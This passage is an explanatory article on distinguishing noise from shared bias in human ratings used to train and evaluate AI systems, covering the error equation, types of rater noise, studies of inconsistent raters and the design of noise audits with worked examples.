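# Separating noise from bias in human judgments used to oversee AI outputs

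## What noise and bias mean when people judge AI outputs

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. These raters (studies also call them annotators, labellers or judges) decide which of two chatbot answers is better, how harmful an answer is, or whether it is correct. Developers use the judgments to train models, compare them and decide which ones to release. Some errors in the judgments differ from rater to rater, or from one day to the next. These are usually called noise, and averaging many judgments shrinks them. Errors common to everybody who might have done the rating are usually called bias, and they stay about the same size however many raters a developer hires.

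### What happens to a rating

Much rating work supplies data for a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data consist of preference labels, each recording which of two AI outputs a rater preferred. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that such a label records a comparison someone made in a particular situation and does not directly measure quality.

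Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin, and the model generates two answers. Answer A is long, warm and fluent, and wrongly says the combination is fine. Answer B is two sentences long, warns of bleeding and suggests calling a doctor. A rater with a queue of other pairs waiting is told to choose the more helpful answer, and picks A. The dataset now holds the prompt, both answers, the rater's choice and often a timestamp. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, it does not reliably identify the rater, and it usually doesn't record how long the person had been working or what they had read beforehand.

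Next comes aggregation. The developer may collect several labels for the pair and keep the majority's choice, or may pass every label on and leave the averaging to the next stage. That stage is the reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to give any output a score. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

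P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If most raters preferred A, answers like A get higher scores, and the chatbot produces more of them.

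This procedure treats each label as a noisy sample of one fixed preference. It assumes that all error in the labels is noise, so enough labels will reveal that preference. This assumption may be false for the ibuprofen pair. If nearly every rater would mistakenly prefer the fluent answer, collecting a thousand labels would only make the developer more certain of the wrong choice.

Many human ratings are not used to train reward models. Safety raters score how harmful an output is, and other raters check whether an answer is factually correct. Developers and researchers also use ratings for comparisons. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored consultations on simulated cases without knowing whether an AI system or a professional had conducted them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) uses 45,796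 ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected from workers, who rated AI responses to tasks from occupations in which they reported relevant experience. Human ratings also serve as the benchmark for automated judges (language models that score other models' outputs), as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes, so a mistake in the human ratings can count against an automated judge that got the answer right.

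### The insurance audit

Much of the vocabulary of noise comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The book grew out of a study at a large insurance company. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), their essay for the New York Times, reports that in 2015, 48 underwriters read realistic summaries of the same risks and set a premium for each, as they did every day at work. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

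The percentage is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. Kahneman describes this calculation in remarks that the blog Conversable Economist quoted in *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). For example, premiums of $800 and $1,400 for the same customer differ by $600 and average $1,100, which gives 55%. The company's claims adjusters did only a little better, with a median difference of 43%, according to strategy+business, in *How noisy is your company*. Kahneman told Frueh (2022), in *Try to design an approach to making a judgment*, that the firm had been completely unaware of the problem.

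Nobody in this study knew the right premium for any customer, but measuring noise doesn't require knowing it. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from the book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, explains why with the example of a shooting range. A biased team's shots land in a tight cluster, low and to the left of the bullseye, while a noisy team's shots land all over the target, centred roughly on the bullseye. From the back of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bullseye is not, the scatter is just as easy to see, but it is impossible to tell which team's shots are off centre.

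A noise audit, in which several people independently judge the same cases, measures how much their judgments vary but not whether they are biased. If all 48 underwriters had been charging too much, the insurance audit could not have revealed it. The same limit applies to ratings of AI outputs. *Advancing Academic Chatbots* (2025) compared people with language models as raters of chatbot answers, and for one system the human scores had an average standard deviation of 0.72, against 0.23 for the models. The models therefore agreed with one another more closely, but the standard deviations don't show whether their scores were closer to the truth.

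### The error equation

The book's "error equation" puts noise and bias on a common scale. Its derivation takes a few lines of algebra.

Take one output, and let T be its reference judgment, the answer against which a rating counts as right or wrong (a verified fact, a test result, an expert ruling). Several raters score the output. Rater i gives the score xᵢ, so that rater's error is eᵢ = xᵢ − T. Call the average of all these errors b. This is the bias on this output. Each rater's error then consists of b plus a remainder dᵢ, which says how far that rater's error lies above or below the average one:

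eᵢ = b + dᵢ

Square both sides:

eᵢ² = b² + 2b·dᵢ + dᵢ²

Now average over the raters. The left side becomes the mean squared error. On the right, b² is the same for everyone and stays as it is:

mean squared error = b² + 2b × (average of the dᵢ) + (average of the dᵢ²)

The middle part is the cross term, and it vanishes because the dᵢ are distances from an average. Those above it exactly offset those below, so they average zero, and 2b times zero is zero. The last part is the variance of the ratings. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the noise. That leaves

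mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This holds for any set of numbers, even if the raters are not independent or their errors do not follow a bell curve. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, pictures a right triangle in which bias and noise are the two short sides and total error is the hypotenuse. The algebra also explains what can be seen from the back of the target. T is the same for every rater, so it drops out of each dᵢ, which is that rater's score minus the average score. We can therefore calculate the noise without knowing T, but not the bias.

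Here are two invented panels of four raters, scoring one answer on a 100-point scale. The reference judgment is 50.

| | Mostly noisy panel | Mostly biased panel |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 40, 50, 56, 58 | 56, 56, 58, 58 |
| Errors | −10, 0, +6, +8 | +6, +6, +8, +8 |
| Bias | 1 | 7 |
| Noise | 7 | 1 |
| Mean squared error of a single rating | 1 + 49 = 50 | 49 + 1 = 50 |
| Average rating | 51 | 57 |
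| Squared error of the average | 1 | 49 |

If a developer picks one rating at random, the expected squared error is 50 for either panel. Averaging a panel's ratings reduces that error to 1 for the noisy panel but only to 49 for the biased one. The biased panel looks better to someone who doesn't know the correct rating, because its members are all within two points of one another. A manager who judged panels by how well the raters agreed would choose the biased panel, even though its average is seven points off.

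The table simplifies by treating each set of four as the only possible raters. A real panel is a sample from a rater pool, the population from which a developer draws its raters, and another four people from the same pool would give a somewhat different average. A later calculation shows how fast this sampling variation shrinks as the panel grows.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

System noise is the unwanted variation among judgments of the same output, and the book divides it by source. In *Noise*, an article summarising the book, Sibony and Sunstein explain the parts with two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. The same division works for people rating chatbot answers.

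Level noise is variation in how lenient raters are on average. For example, one rater might usually give chatbot answers 8 out of 10, while another rarely gives the same answers more than 6.

Pattern noise is the stable variation between raters that remains after accounting for their general severity. It arises because raters respond differently to particular outputs. One rater heavily penalizes medical answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor but tolerates untidy computer code, while another does the reverse. Suppose both have the same usual score, and each rates the type of answer they dislike two points below it and the other type two points above. Over one medical answer and one coding answer, their averages are identical, so there is no level noise, but their scores differ by four points on each answer. *Improving human decision-making by reducing bias and noise* (Hai-Jew, 2023),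 a review of the book, quotes its explanation that pattern errors add up to zero for every judge and every case but still contribute to noise because the calculation squares them before adding them.

Occasion noise is the variation in one rater's judgments of the same output at different times. For example, a rater might give an answer 7 on Monday morning, then fail to recognise it late on Friday and give it 5. The effect can be large even in skilled work. When software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average, according to Kahneman and colleagues.

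These parts combine through their squares, as bias and noise do: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise². (Some accounts of the book use "pattern noise" for pattern and occasion noise together. Here it means only the stable part.) In their New York Times essay, the three authors say that pattern noise is usually the largest of the three. Their evidence comes from courts, insurers and similar institutions, so their claim is only a reasonable first guess about chatbot ratings. Measuring the actual sizes requires repeated ratings and an audit. A single rating isn't enough, because noise is a property of a set of judgments. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that it makes no sense to say that noise produced the error in one particular judgment.

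### Shared error

"Bias" has two meanings, which Kahneman separates in the same interview. In the mathematics of accuracy, it is an average error. In psychology, it is a mental mechanism that inclines a person to a certain mistake. People can each have a psychological bias without producing an average error as a group. The New York Times essay describes a hypothetical company where some recruiters favour men and others favour women. Every recruiter is biased in the psychological sense, but the company's hiring could be unbiased overall, and very noisy. Likewise, if half the raters in a pool favour long answers and the other half favour short ones, the result is pattern noise, which a large enough panel will average away.

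The shared error on an output is the error that would remain after averaging unlimited raters from the same pool. It equals b in the error equation when the whole pool does the rating. If nearly everyone in the pool favors answers for being long, a long answer has a positive shared error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this preference for length among the common faults of preference data, along with the fault in the ibuprofen example, where raters prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent.

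Shared errors can differ in size and direction from one output to the next. The average bias is the mean of the shared errors over all the outputs judged, and the output-specific shared error is the part that varies between outputs. Suppose a pool of raters overrates every long answer by 10 points and underrates every short one by 10, and the test set has equal numbers of each. The average bias is zero, but every score is 10 points wrong, and adding more raters from that pool would not help. *Noise* gives a similar example from insurance, in which a company that overprices one policy and underprices another by the same amount has made two mistakes, though it has no overall bias.

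The two parts do different damage. A pool that gives every output five points too many has an average bias that a developer can subtract, once someone has measured it, and that does no harm to a comparison between two models, since both gain the same five points. Output-specific shared error is more troublesome. If one model writes longer answers than the other and the pool overrates length, the comparison itself comes out wrong. The audiology study shows how hard this is to see from the ratings alone. All four of its raters scored the AI consultations above the human ones, by margins that ran from 0.64 to 2.34 points, and the AI won 107 of the 115 cases in which one rater scored both consultations. The result also held when the researchers left out each rater in turn. Noise is a poor explanation for a result that steady. But if all four raters had happened to like something superficial about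 the AI's style, the figures could have looked just the same. (There is no particular sign that they did.)

Noise can also turn into shared error. Tired or upset raters produce occasion noise as long as their moods vary independently around a stable average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressing or exhausting work could instead push raters' preferences in one direction for months. Averaging their ratings would not remove this shift, even if no rater influenced another. They have a plan to test this hypothesis but no measurements so far.

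There is firmer evidence that inconsistent raters can lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. The majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters' answers had scattered around the same average as everyone else's, removing them should have changed the averages little. It seems, then, that a rater can be both noisy and biased, and that a bigger panel won't always cancel out noisy raters' errors. The filtering doesn't show whether the averages were closer to the truth with or without those raters.

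### Why squared error is a convention

The error equation is tidy because it squares the errors, a practice that goes back to the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss in the late eighteenth century. Squaring makes one error of 10 points count as much as a hundred errors of one point, and it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Neither rule measures how much harm an error does. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of the book, highlights a passage in which the authors concede this. Underestimating the maximum load of an elevator wastes some money, but overestimating it may kill people.

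When people approve or reject AI outputs, one kind of mistake is often more harmful than the other. Suppose two panels each check 100 outputs, ten of which contain a dangerous fault. The first panel approves five faulty outputs and rejects five sound ones. The second approves one faulty output and rejects nine sound ones. Both make ten mistakes, so with approval coded as 1 and rejection as 0, they have the same mean squared error, 0.10. The first panel has no average bias, because its wrong approvals and wrong rejections balance, while the second is biased towards rejection. If a missed fault does as much harm as 20 false alarms, the first panel's mistakes do 105 units of harm (five times 20, plus five) and the second's do 29 (20 plus nine), so the second panel is much better despite its bias.

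Averaging is also less attractive than the error equation suggests when some mistakes are far worse than others. Prospect objects that in such cases a spread of judgments that includes the right one may be preferable to everyone converging on a figure that could be wrong. If one rater in five spots a dangerous fault in an answer and the majority outvotes that rater, the panel has reduced its noise but approved a dangerous answer. The equation is still arithmetically correct, but someone has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before choosing to minimise mean squared error.

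A more basic limit is that the equation needs a true value, T. The book says the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", where a true value is hard to obtain, and Prospect's reviewer wonders how this fits with the book's heavy use of criminal sentencing as an example. A pharmacist could supply T for the ibuprofen answer, but it is less clear that many other ratings have one. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each may apply their own meaning with perfect consistency. We can still measure how far apart such raters are, but calling the difference an error requires deciding which meaning the rating was supposed to capture.

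## Deciding which disagreements count as errors

Counting the errors in a set of ratings requires first deciding what a correct rating would be. If a rater pool's scores for one answer average 70, the shared error is +20 against a reference judgment of 50, but −5 against one of 75. A noise audit can measure variation without a reference, but it can't show which of that variation is unwanted. If scores differ because people want different things from a chatbot, training the raters to agree would discard information about what users want.

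### Choosing a reference

A verified fact is the obvious reference for a question like whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. It can fail because the source is out of date or because the question has two right answers. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. A developer who accepts only one of these years will count some correct ratings as errors.

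A developer can check computer code by running it. The result doesn't depend on anyone's mood, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to test. A sorting program may pass every test and still fail on lists with repeated values if no test includes such a list. A test can also reject a correct program for printing its result in an unexpected format.

Expert rulings apply to more cases, but experts' judgments vary too, as the insurance underwriters' did. A single specialist's ruling adds that person's noise to the reference. Asking several specialists to rule independently would expose this noise, but not a mistaken belief that the whole profession shares.

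A written rule makes ratings easier to check, but following it doesn't guarantee a correct rating. For example, a rule might require raters to mark an answer unsafe if it gives a drug dose without advising the user to see a doctor. Raters who followed this rule would mark an answer unsafe even if it correctly repeated the dose printed on a packet of aspirin. Rules and instructions may also fail to settle a case. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept such as "stereotype" has no clear definition. Either can leave a task without a single correct response.

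For some questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, the only plausible reference is what a defined population would think on reflection. The choice of population can then determine the answer. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians, of whom 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. Harm ratings can also depend on the population. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, used only English prompts and raters based in the United States, so its averages can't represent a worldwide view of harm.

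### One right answer, several, or none

The standard view treats disagreement as error around one right answer, and it suits much rating work. If five raters check a multiplication and one gets it wrong, nobody would attribute the disagreement to different values. Ghafouri and colleagues criticise the standard view but accept it as a reasonable approximation when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable opinions, and can record them without distortion. There is also a practical argument for it. Somebody must eventually settle the differences, because a chatbot has to send one reply and a company has to release a model or not. And if no rating could be wrong, we couldn't tell a careful rater from a careless one.

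Others see much of the disagreement as legitimate difference in values or interpretation. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, using three sets of social media posts labelled for offensiveness or hate speech. Earlier research had found that a label is often wrong when a classifier gives it a low probability throughout training. Anand and colleagues found that classifiers trained on majority labels were less confident about posts on which the raters disagreed. They then trained a model to predict each rater's own label. On posts where the original classifier had given the majority's label a probability below one half, the new model was more confident about the minority's labels than about the majority's.

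This suggests that the minority labels contained a pattern a model could learn. It doesn't show that the labels were legitimate, since a rater's consistent mistake is also predictable. The result would look much the same if the majority had been wrong about those posts.

*Hidden Consensus* addresses the question more directly by letting people accept more than one answer. Twenty Malaysian participants judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts about local life and politics. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who marked every answer acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had majority support. A procedure that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. Answers in one of the three positions had majority support on 73 prompts but ranked first on only 14.

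Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or about 65%. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, an answer would have had about a 72% chance of getting at least two votes out of three, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such answers, close to the actual 79%. So the 79% shows that people found most of the answers acceptable, but not that the answers reflected different cultural outlooks.

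The raters' written reasons are better evidence of that. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice. Two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, praising that balance in the recorded reasons. If the study had made the raters pick one answer, it could have created a disagreement among people who were content with both.

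A third possibility is that some raters have no view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a line of survey research that began in 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later researchers found that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers. The best argument for this position is that differences in values between people can't explain why one person rates the same thing inconsistently. In the PRISM dataset, one rater saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

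Whether it matters that a rater has no preference depends on the reference the ratings are compared against. If the question is whether a drug combination is safe, a rater with no opinion only adds noise around a correct answer that a pharmacist can still supply. If the reference is the raters' own considered view and they don't have one, their answers have no correct value to deviate from, so averaging a thousand of them would give a precise number that doesn't measure anyone's preference.

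### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, according to what produced them.

| Type | What produced the rating | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | The rating changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
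| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the output or misunderstands the task | A high score for an obvious failure | Repair the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though perhaps a weakly formed one | The rating is stable over time and across wordings | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

In the paper's notation, a rater's preference between two answers can be 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means that no preference exists. The rating form records a 0 or a 1 in all three cases, so a developer can't tell from one rating whether a preference exists. The diagnostics therefore use several ratings. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of two answers, or compare a rater's scores on different items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, the paper suggests treating two scores as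 consistent if they are within about 15 points of each other. A rater who meets that standard on 17 of 20 repeated items has a consistency of 0.85.

These checks miss an important kind of disagreement, in which raters understand "helpful" differently but each applies one meaning consistently. Detecting it requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how groups of raters respond to particular items.

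### Sorting the inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the scheme on 44 cases from PRISM in which one rater had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the constructed preferences, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. In one of the measurement artifacts, a reply that only repeated the user's question got 47 one time and 1 another.

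These classes depended on the researchers' judgment as well as the scores. The researchers labelled large swings on greetings and thanks as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one score to another, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases with such generic content are in that class. But PRISM's ratings come from whole conversations, and a rater who gave the same polite "You're welcome!" 100 and then 50 may have been scoring the advice that came before it. The 44 cases are all large contradictions, so they don't show what share of ordinary ratings are non-attitudes.

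PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers compared each rater's scores for similar prompts. In three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and a differently worded request to manipulate its boron levels at 0. In four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be clearly worse, but raters scored it more than 15 points lower than the other prompt in 7.9% of comparisons.

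Two of the equivalent pairs show why individual inconsistency and shared error need separate measurements. For a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences almost cancelled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, 24.2% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters from the same pool probably wouldn't have removed this gap of about 15 points.

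If the reactor prompts are equivalent, the wording caused a shared error on at least one of them. But one prompt mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions maximizing power output, so a thoughtful rater might see a difference. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would strengthen confidence in those decisions.

### What a flipped label shows

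Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency when they found that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected for the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the rater scored. A low ratio means that the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

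They then simulated panels of five raters. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew a panel from the full pool, the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and took its majority verdict on whether the harm score exceeded 50. Panels of the more consistent raters reached a different verdict from full-pool panels on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent raters did so on 11.

The paper's abstract describes the 13.2 points as the shift in mean ratings that filtering causes, but the analysis gives them as the gap between the two halves, with the more consistent raters scoring prompts as more harmful. If the halves are equal in size and rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by half the gap, about 6.6 points.

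The paper concludes that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, but its measure of consistency may account for part of this. Suppose a privacy theme contains a harmless question about where executives studied and a worrying request for details about schoolchildren. One rater scores these 5 and 90, and another scores them 85 and 90. The second looks more consistent because their scores within the theme are closer together, although the first may have judged the prompts better. This weakens the case that noisy raters share a bias, because discernment can show up as noise in the ratio.

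When filtering out inconsistent raters flips a label, even a perfect measure of consistency wouldn't show which label is right. For example, panels from the full pool might vote three to two that a student's question about security testing is harmless, while panels of consistent raters vote three to two that it is harmful. If the reference is the ruling of a security specialist, who calls the question harmless because every introductory textbook contains the same information, filtering has replaced a correct label with a wrong one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't enough for validity, and that it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves reward models.

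### Objections and replies

One objection is that existing statistical models could already handle inconsistent ratings by giving each rater a separate reliability and each output its own difficulty, then fitting whatever pattern the inconsistencies have. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but reply that a rating with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording, and that extra noise parameters would blur the distinction. They accept that if a rater prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts, this can be a real but weak preference that is defensible to train on. They object to training on ratings when no preference exists, or when the variation follows something a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers.

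Careless raters might also explain the findings. The paper reports that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict who will be inconsistent. Inconsistent raters are therefore hard to screen out in advance, but these results don't rule out ordinary lapses, since a person can pass an attention check and misread the next item.

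In their example of a job with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the $5,000 bill. They are more cautious about whether the inconsistencies matter for finished models. A critic might argue that the inconsistencies are rare in practice or cancel out during training, and they agree that settling this will take larger studies.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

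*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) offers a model that separates differences of interpretation from lapses and from the effect of forcing raters to pick one option. The model starts from each rater's stable response set, which is all the options the rater would consistently endorse when working carefully. For a yes-or-no question, the possible sets are "yes" alone, "no" alone, and both.

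For one output, let θ* be the list of shares of the pool holding each set. A matrix E gives the chance that a lapse turns one set into another. A matrix F gives the chance of picking each option when the form allows only one. The shares of forced choices, o, are then

o = F × E × θ*

Suppose a user asks for a joke for a colleague's fortieth birthday, and the chatbot writes, "Don't worry, your knees retired years ago." Raters must say whether this is demeaning. Of every 100 raters in the pool, 20 would on careful reflection accept only "yes", 40 would accept only "no", and 40 would accept either, since it depends on how well the colleagues know each other. Assume that 10% of each group have a lapse, with their answers split evenly between the other two positions, and that people who find both options reasonable choose "yes" one time in three.

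| Stage | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judgment | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| After lapses | 18 + 2 + 2 = 22 | 36 + 1 + 2 = 39 | 36 + 1 + 2 = 39 |
| After a forced choice | 22 + 13 = 35 | 39 + 26 = 65 | not available |

The developer sees a 65% majority for "no", yet 60% of the pool would, on reflection, have accepted "yes" as a reasonable answer. If the developer's policy is to withhold any joke that at least half of people could reasonably call demeaning, a developer who relies on the forced choices will let this one through. A panel of a million raters would still split about 35 to 65, because the forced choice and the lapses, which look random in each individual, both bias the percentage.

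The developer also can't work out the underlying shares from the result. A pool with no lapses, in which 35% accept only "yes" and 65% only "no", would produce the same split, and so would one in which 15% accept only "yes", 25% only "no" and 60% either. The share who find "yes" reasonable is 35% in the first pool and 75% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without lapses, forced choices reveal the underlying shares only if the form has an option for every response set. The developer can fix this here by adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the example, this would recover the shares of 22%, 39% and 39%, apart from any distortion caused by lapses.

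The model assumes that, on any given output, all raters are equally likely to lapse and resolve a forced choice with the same probabilities. It also assumes that every rater has a stable response set, so it cannot represent Ghafouri's non-attitudes.

The choice of form can matter a good deal. Guerdan and colleagues reanalysed toxicity ratings of online comments, collected on a form that didn't let raters mark every option they found reasonable. Nobody asked the raters what else they would have accepted, but if just 5% of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", the estimated share of toxic comments doubles. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later, published version of the work, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In its tests, automated judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed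 up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

### Sorting disagreements before an audit

A developer can do most of this sorting with a small pilot.

1. Write down what the ratings are for, and who or what will settle a dispute. If the aim is to keep dangerous drug advice away from users, use a pharmacist's ruling, even if users prefer the other answer.
2. Have several raters judge a few dozen outputs independently. Let them mark every option they find reasonable, include "cannot judge", and ask for a one-line reason.
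3. Read the reasons for faults in the task, such as missing context or a word that raters understand differently. Repair these and collect the ratings again, because until then the raters may be answering different questions.
4. Show each rater some of the same outputs in a later session, and reword some of the others. If a fact, test or expert can settle the matter, treat self-contradiction as noise. If the reference is the raters' own view, consider whether they have one, and drop the item or ask something narrower.
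5. Compare the remaining disagreements with the reference. Where it supports one answer, count the other ratings as errors. Where it allows several, accept them all. Where it is a population's view, keep the percentages, since differences between people are part of what the ratings are meant to measure.

Two people should sort the disagreements separately, without knowing which model produced which output. If they often disagree about whether a rating is an error, the developer needs a clearer reference before paying for an audit.

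## Running a noise audit on a panel of raters

Once a developer has decided which disagreements count as errors, a noise audit can measure how large those errors are and how much comes from level, pattern and occasion noise. The audit needs careful design because later analysis cannot make up for data that was never collected.

### Setting up the audit

A noise audit should begin with a random sample of the outputs that raters see in normal work, because pattern noise depends heavily on what is in the sample. HealthBench is a large dataset that includes physicians' verdicts on AI answers to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians agreed about clearly good or bad answers but split over borderline ones. An audit made up of clear cases would find little noise, and it wouldn't show how much pattern noise the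 same raters produce on ordinary outputs.

The audit should also use the normal rating form. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both 1–7 scores and direct choices for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. In 58% of the pairs, the two methods gave different results for which answer was better or whether the answers were tied. An audit of scores may therefore be a poor guide to the noise in preference labels.

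The next step is to set up a crossed design, in which every rater judges every output. If raters see different outputs, a rater's low average can mean a harsh rater or a poor batch of outputs, so the audit can't isolate level noise. If each output gets only one rating, the audit can't measure system noise. A developer who can't afford to have everyone rate everything can still have all the raters judge a shared subset of outputs.

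Raters must work independently, without seeing one another's scores or discussing the outputs. If they confer, level and pattern noise both look smaller than they are, and there is no way to recover the scores they would have given alone. It also helps to show each rater the outputs in a different random order. Otherwise all the raters will judge the same last few outputs when tired, which could produce a shared error.

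Each rater also needs an identifier that stays the same across sessions. Without identifiers, a developer can measure system noise from how much the scores for each output vary, but can't divide it into level and pattern noise or match a rater's repeated judgments. Other analyses can go wrong too, because they have to treat a hundred ratings from one harsh rater as independent evidence, which they aren't. *Who and What?* (2026) reproduced an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset of human ratings, and every statistically significant effect disappeared once the model allowed for differences between individual raters.

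The last step is to show raters some of the same outputs again in a later session, mixed in with new ones. Without these repeats, you can't separate occasion noise from pattern noise, because a surprising score could come from a passing mood or a lasting opinion. The delay makes it harder for raters to remember their first answers. It also gives their moods time to change, since someone in a bad mood all Monday will look like a harsh rater in Monday's data.

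### A small worked example

Suppose raters A, B and C each score three chatbot answers out of 10.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Rater B | 8 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Rater C | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Output's average | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

System noise is the square root of the average variance of the scores within each output. The scores for output 1 are 0, 2 and −2 points from their average of 6, so their variance is (0 + 4 + 4)/3 = 2.667. The variance is 0.667 for output 2 and 2 for output 3. The average of the three variances is 1.778, so the system noise is about 1.33 points.

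We calculate level noise from the raters' averages in the right-hand column. These are 6, 7 and 5, so their variance is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.667.

For pattern noise, we need to know what score each rater would have given if only general severity and the output's average mattered. That is the rater's average plus the output's average, minus the overall average. Rater C's score for output 2 should have been 5 + 5 − 6 = 4, but C gave it 6, which leaves +2 unexplained. The same subtraction for all nine scores gives these remainders:

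| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Rater B | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rater C | −1 | +2 | −1 |

Their squares add up to 10, and 10/9 = 1.111. This is the pattern variance, which includes occasion noise because nobody rated the same item twice. The level and pattern variances add up to the total, 0.667 + 1.111 = 1.778, and level noise is 37.5% of it.

The outputs' averages also differ, but those differences aren't noise, since some answers may be better than others. Checking whether 6, 5 and 7 are the right scores is a separate task that requires reference judgments.

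### From three raters to the whole pool

These figures describe three raters' scores for three outputs. A developer usually wants to know about the whole rater pool, which requires correcting the calculation. With so few outputs, C's fondness for output 2 noticeably raises C's average, so the level variance includes some pattern noise.

Analysis of variance makes the correction. It is the basis of generalizability theory, which Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, used to separate the effects of raters, tasks and their interactions on essay scores. The method first turns each source of variation into a "mean square":

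raters' mean square = 3 outputs × (0² + 1² + 1²) / (3 − 1) = 3

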